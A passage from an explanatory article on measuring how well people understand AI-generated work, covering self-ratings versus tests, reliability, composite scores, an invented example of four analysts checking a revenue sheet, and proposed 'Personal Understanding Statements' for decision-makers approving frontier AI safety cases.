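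Even the uncorrected figure is very uncertain with a small sample. A correlation of 0.3 among 16 people, the number in the PISTA study, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.69. So people who explain more might rate themselves slightly lower on average, or the two scores might agree closely. A researcher would need about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and about 134 people for a correlation of 0.24.

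Comparing two interfaces takes fewer people if everyone uses both. Even so, a study of 16 people has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 0.75 times the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the same chance would require about 90 people. A small study that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a useful improvement.

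### Bad measures or different qualities

Self-reports often agree only weakly with behaviour. Dang and colleagues cite large studies and reviews covering self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity, in which average correlations ranged from 0 to 0.20. Researchers disagree about whether this means the measures are poor or that they measure different things.

Those who blame the measures point to the low reliability of many behavioural tasks. Reliability depends on how much people differ from one another:

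reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears. Nearly everyone is slower when the word RED appears in green, which makes the task excellent for demonstrating this slowdown. But people differ little in how much they slow down, so the task is poor at distinguishing between them. Dang and colleagues call this the reliability paradox, a term from earlier work.

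A test of understanding can have the same problem. Suppose everyone who uses one interface notices that the sheet counts refunds as sales, and nobody who uses the other does. A question about refunds would separate the two groups, but everyone within a group would give the same answer, so within that group the answers couldn't correlate with self-ratings or any other measure. The question is useful for comparing interfaces, but a researcher who wants to know which analysts need training has to find questions that people using the same interface answer differently.

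Some behavioural measures are reliable and still correlate weakly with self-reports, so unreliable tasks can't be the whole explanation. Dang and colleagues think self-reports and behavioural tasks often measure different things. A questionnaire asks how people usually behave across many situations, whereas a task typically shows the best they can do in one unusual situation. In one study they cite, people with manipulative or callous traits reported less empathy but did no worse on reliable tests of it, which suggests they could empathise but tended not to. Similarly, an analyst may be able to trace a formula during a test but rarely do so at work.

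*Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* found that performance on a task in which people must suddenly stop a planned action was largely unrelated to questionnaire scores. It offers the same two explanations for these newer results. The task may capture momentary behaviour while questionnaires cover weeks or longer, or the task may be too unreliable. A large study it cites found that behavioural measures of impulsivity were less stable over time than self-reports, which fits both explanations.

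When behaviour and self-ratings disagree, people sometimes assume that behaviour is the better measure. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) provides some support for this. It reanalysed three experiments in which people decided whether to follow a robot's recommendations. Whether someone followed the first recommendation predicted their later compliance better than a questionnaire about their disposition to trust. In the third experiment, people who followed the first recommendation followed later ones about 12 percentage points more often. Each extra point on the questionnaire was associated with about five percentage points less compliance, the opposite of what its developers would expect.

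That comparison favours the behavioural measure because it uses compliance to predict more compliance, which in Campbell and Fiske's terms is closer to reliability than to validity. The questionnaire may also have been the wrong one, since it came from research on online shopping and its developers had never checked it against people's behaviour.

In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, questionnaires predicted outcomes related to French students' social and emotional skills better than a behavioural task did. Teachers' answers had the highest correlation with behaviour and school outcomes, although researchers had expected the teacher questionnaire to be the worst measure. The students all attended schools in low-income areas, so the ranking might be different elsewhere.

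Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities when two measures of a quality disagree: neither measures it, only one does, or the quality is not a single thing. The third is a serious possibility for understanding. Speith and colleagues treat explaining and predicting as separate abilities in their abilities account, and Baer and colleagues found people who could predict the AI but named the wrong rule.

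A researcher can learn more about why measures disagree by giving each one twice, on two comparable sheets. If people's explanation scores on one sheet barely predict their scores on the other, the measure is too noisy to correlate well with any other measure. If explanation scores and test scores are both stable but correlate weakly, they probably reflect different abilities. Self-ratings are different because even a perfect measure of what people believe about their understanding would disagree with a test whenever they were over-confident.

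### One score or several

A composite score gives the researcher a single result to report, which reduces the risk of trying many measures and publishing only the one that showed an effect. It also reduces noise if the components measure the same thing.

But in a composite, a high score on one measure offsets a low score on another. Suppose one analyst's self-rating is 1.5 standard deviations above average and her test score is 1.5 below, while another analyst is average on both. Their composites are identical, although the over-confident analyst is much more likely to sign a faulty sheet. Among people with the same test score, the most over-confident person gets the highest composite.

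A composite score can also hide which component produced a result. Webb and colleagues warn that when an overall index is related to something else, often only one component is responsible. If PISTA's users had scored higher on an average of ratings, explanations and detected issues, a reader might assume that all three had improved substantially.

The alternative is a profile, which preserves disagreements by keeping the scores separate. But profiles are noisier than they look. If an explanation score has a reliability of 0.6, its typical error is √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63 standard deviations, so someone who scores half a standard deviation above average could easily have a true score below average. Sorting people into "high" and "low" on four measures also creates 16 profiles, so a study of 16 people would have an average of one person in each.

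For most studies, it makes sense to average scores within each kind of measure and keep the kinds separate. For example, the researcher can combine ten test questions into a test score and several specific ratings into a self-rating. The test score should be the main result, and the researcher should say so before collecting the data. The other scores can then help explain it.

### Four analysts who disagree with themselves

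In this invented example, four analysts review the same revenue sheet. It contains 12 formulas, and an analyst has to click on a formula to see it. The AI's explanation is on the screen during the review, but not while the analysts explain the sheet or take the test. The test has ten questions, each with four options, about what would happen to the totals if certain orders changed.

| | Self-rating (of 7) | Explanation | Formulas opened | Test score (of 10) |
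|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | Long and detailed | 11 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | Short and correct | 10 | 9 |
| Chloe | 6 | Detailed, with one wrong rule | 9 | 9 |
| Dev | 6 | Short and correct | 0 | 9 |

Ana looks excellent until the test, where she scores hardly better than someone guessing. She may have memorised the AI's explanation and opened the formulas without working through them. The questions may also have been confusing. Verheyden and colleagues know of no shared guidelines for writing questionnaires of this kind, so researchers can't assume a test is sound just because it has an answer key. The researcher should show Ana a question she got wrong, with the formula in view, and ask her to work through it aloud. Her low score was fair if she misreads the formula, but if she reads it correctly and had misunderstood the question, the question needs rewriting and her score is weak evidence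 of what she understands. Until the researcher has checked this, Ana's results don't support letting her approve sheets alone.

Ben scored well on every measure except his self-rating. He may be under-confident, or he may have judged himself by a higher standard after seeing how many formulas there were. The researcher can ask him how likely each of his answers is to be right. If he says about 90%, he is well calibrated about this sheet and the rating scale meant something different to him. If he says 40%, he underestimates himself.

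Chloe resembles the people in the study by Baer and colleagues who predicted well but described the wrong rule. She says the formula uses the customer's region, but it uses the warehouse's region. The two are the same for most orders, including nearly all those in the test. The researcher needs to ask her about an order where they differ, such as one that a northern warehouse sent to a southern customer. If Chloe assigns it to the south, she has been using a rule that usually works, and she will miss errors when the regions differ. If she assigns it to the north, she may know how the formula works and have described it badly.

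Dev never opened a formula, so he can't have seen how the agent calculated the totals. He may have predicted them by reading the AI's explanation carefully or by knowing how revenue sheets usually work. His results are good evidence that he can predict this sheet, but weak evidence that he checked it. The deciding test is to give him a second sheet in which the agent counts refunds as sales and the AI's explanation doesn't mention it. If Dev again opens no formulas and misses the problem, his score on the first sheet depended on the agent behaving as usual. If he opens the right formula, he may know when a sheet needs checking.

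Each of these checks helps the researcher choose between competing accounts of the person, because the accounts predict different results, so the checks shouldn't simply be averaged in with the other measures. The test was also so short that nine right answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Ben, Chloe and Dev could therefore differ quite a lot in how well they can predict the sheet.

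### Arguing that one person understands enough

For some decisions, one particular person must understand enough to take responsibility. For example, a chief executive may have to decide whether to deploy an AI system based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, worries that these documents reflect people's understanding less and less, because people write them in a hurry and increasingly with AI. Readers of a fluent safety case can feel they understand the system until someone asks them to explain it.

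Bloomfield proposes two documents. An *Understanding Basis* justifies why the available analysis is good enough for the decision. A *Personal Understanding Statement* sets out what the decision-maker personally understands, so that others can challenge it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops both for decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

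The statement is a small argument whose main claim is that the person understands enough to make this decision. The person has to support that claim for four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and the choice to consider this decision instead of an alternative. Weak support for the last can undermine the rest, because someone can understand a proposal perfectly and still be considering the wrong decision.

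For each of the four, the person shows that they can reason about it, explain it, predict what would follow if something changed, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. They can rely on an expert for part of the argument if they know what that part contributes and can justify trusting the expert.

They also keep a register of what they don't understand, recording how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on it. The analyst could keep a similar register for her sheet. She might not know how the spreadsheet program stores dates, which doesn't matter if the dates are right. But every converted total depends on the exchange rates, so if she doesn't know where they came from, she has to find out, give a good reason to trust whoever supplied them, or refuse to sign.

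Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Four team members each drafted part of a statement. The tests they designed include these:

- The decision-maker explains the system to a colleague without notes and answers 15 minutes of questions. The colleague must then be able to restate the hazards and controls correctly.
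- An expert prepares six changes in secret, such as halving the number of people available to review code. The decision-maker predicts the effects in writing and must get at least five right or give good reasons.
- An expert plants two or three serious errors in a plausible analysis without revealing how many. The decision-maker must find and explain all of them.

These tests resemble the explanation tasks, predictions and planted errors that researchers use in experiments. They suit this purpose better than a composite score would because a reviewer can see which abilities the person demonstrated, where they relied on others and which gaps remain. The reviewer can then judge the person's understanding to be sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

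Drafting the statement led team members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument. One was uneasy because the argument looked so complete, and worried that a good argument can make people feel they understand something before they do. In this method, such unease is a reason to look for a hidden problem.

But nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass them make better decisions. Some of the pass criteria also look weak. In one version of the explanation test, the decision-maker passes if a listener who doesn't know the safety argument can repeat it afterwards, so a clear but false explanation would pass. The planted-error test allows any number of well-argued false alarms, so it could favour someone who questions everything.

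A more basic limitation of the register is that people can list only the gaps they know about. Ana, for example, would not have listed the formulas. Barrett and colleagues partly address this with the tests and a list of prompts that people work through for each part of the argument. They leave open how far a chain of reliance can extend, for example when a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

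The method also takes far too much work for an ordinary revenue sheet, and its results would be hard to compare across hundreds of people using two interfaces. It makes more sense for a rare decision with serious consequences and one accountable person. Before an organisation relies on it, researchers could have several people prepare statements about the same system and have different experts judge each one. They would learn whether the experts agree on who passed, and whether those who passed are better at rejecting a safety case with a serious flaw that none of the tests covered.
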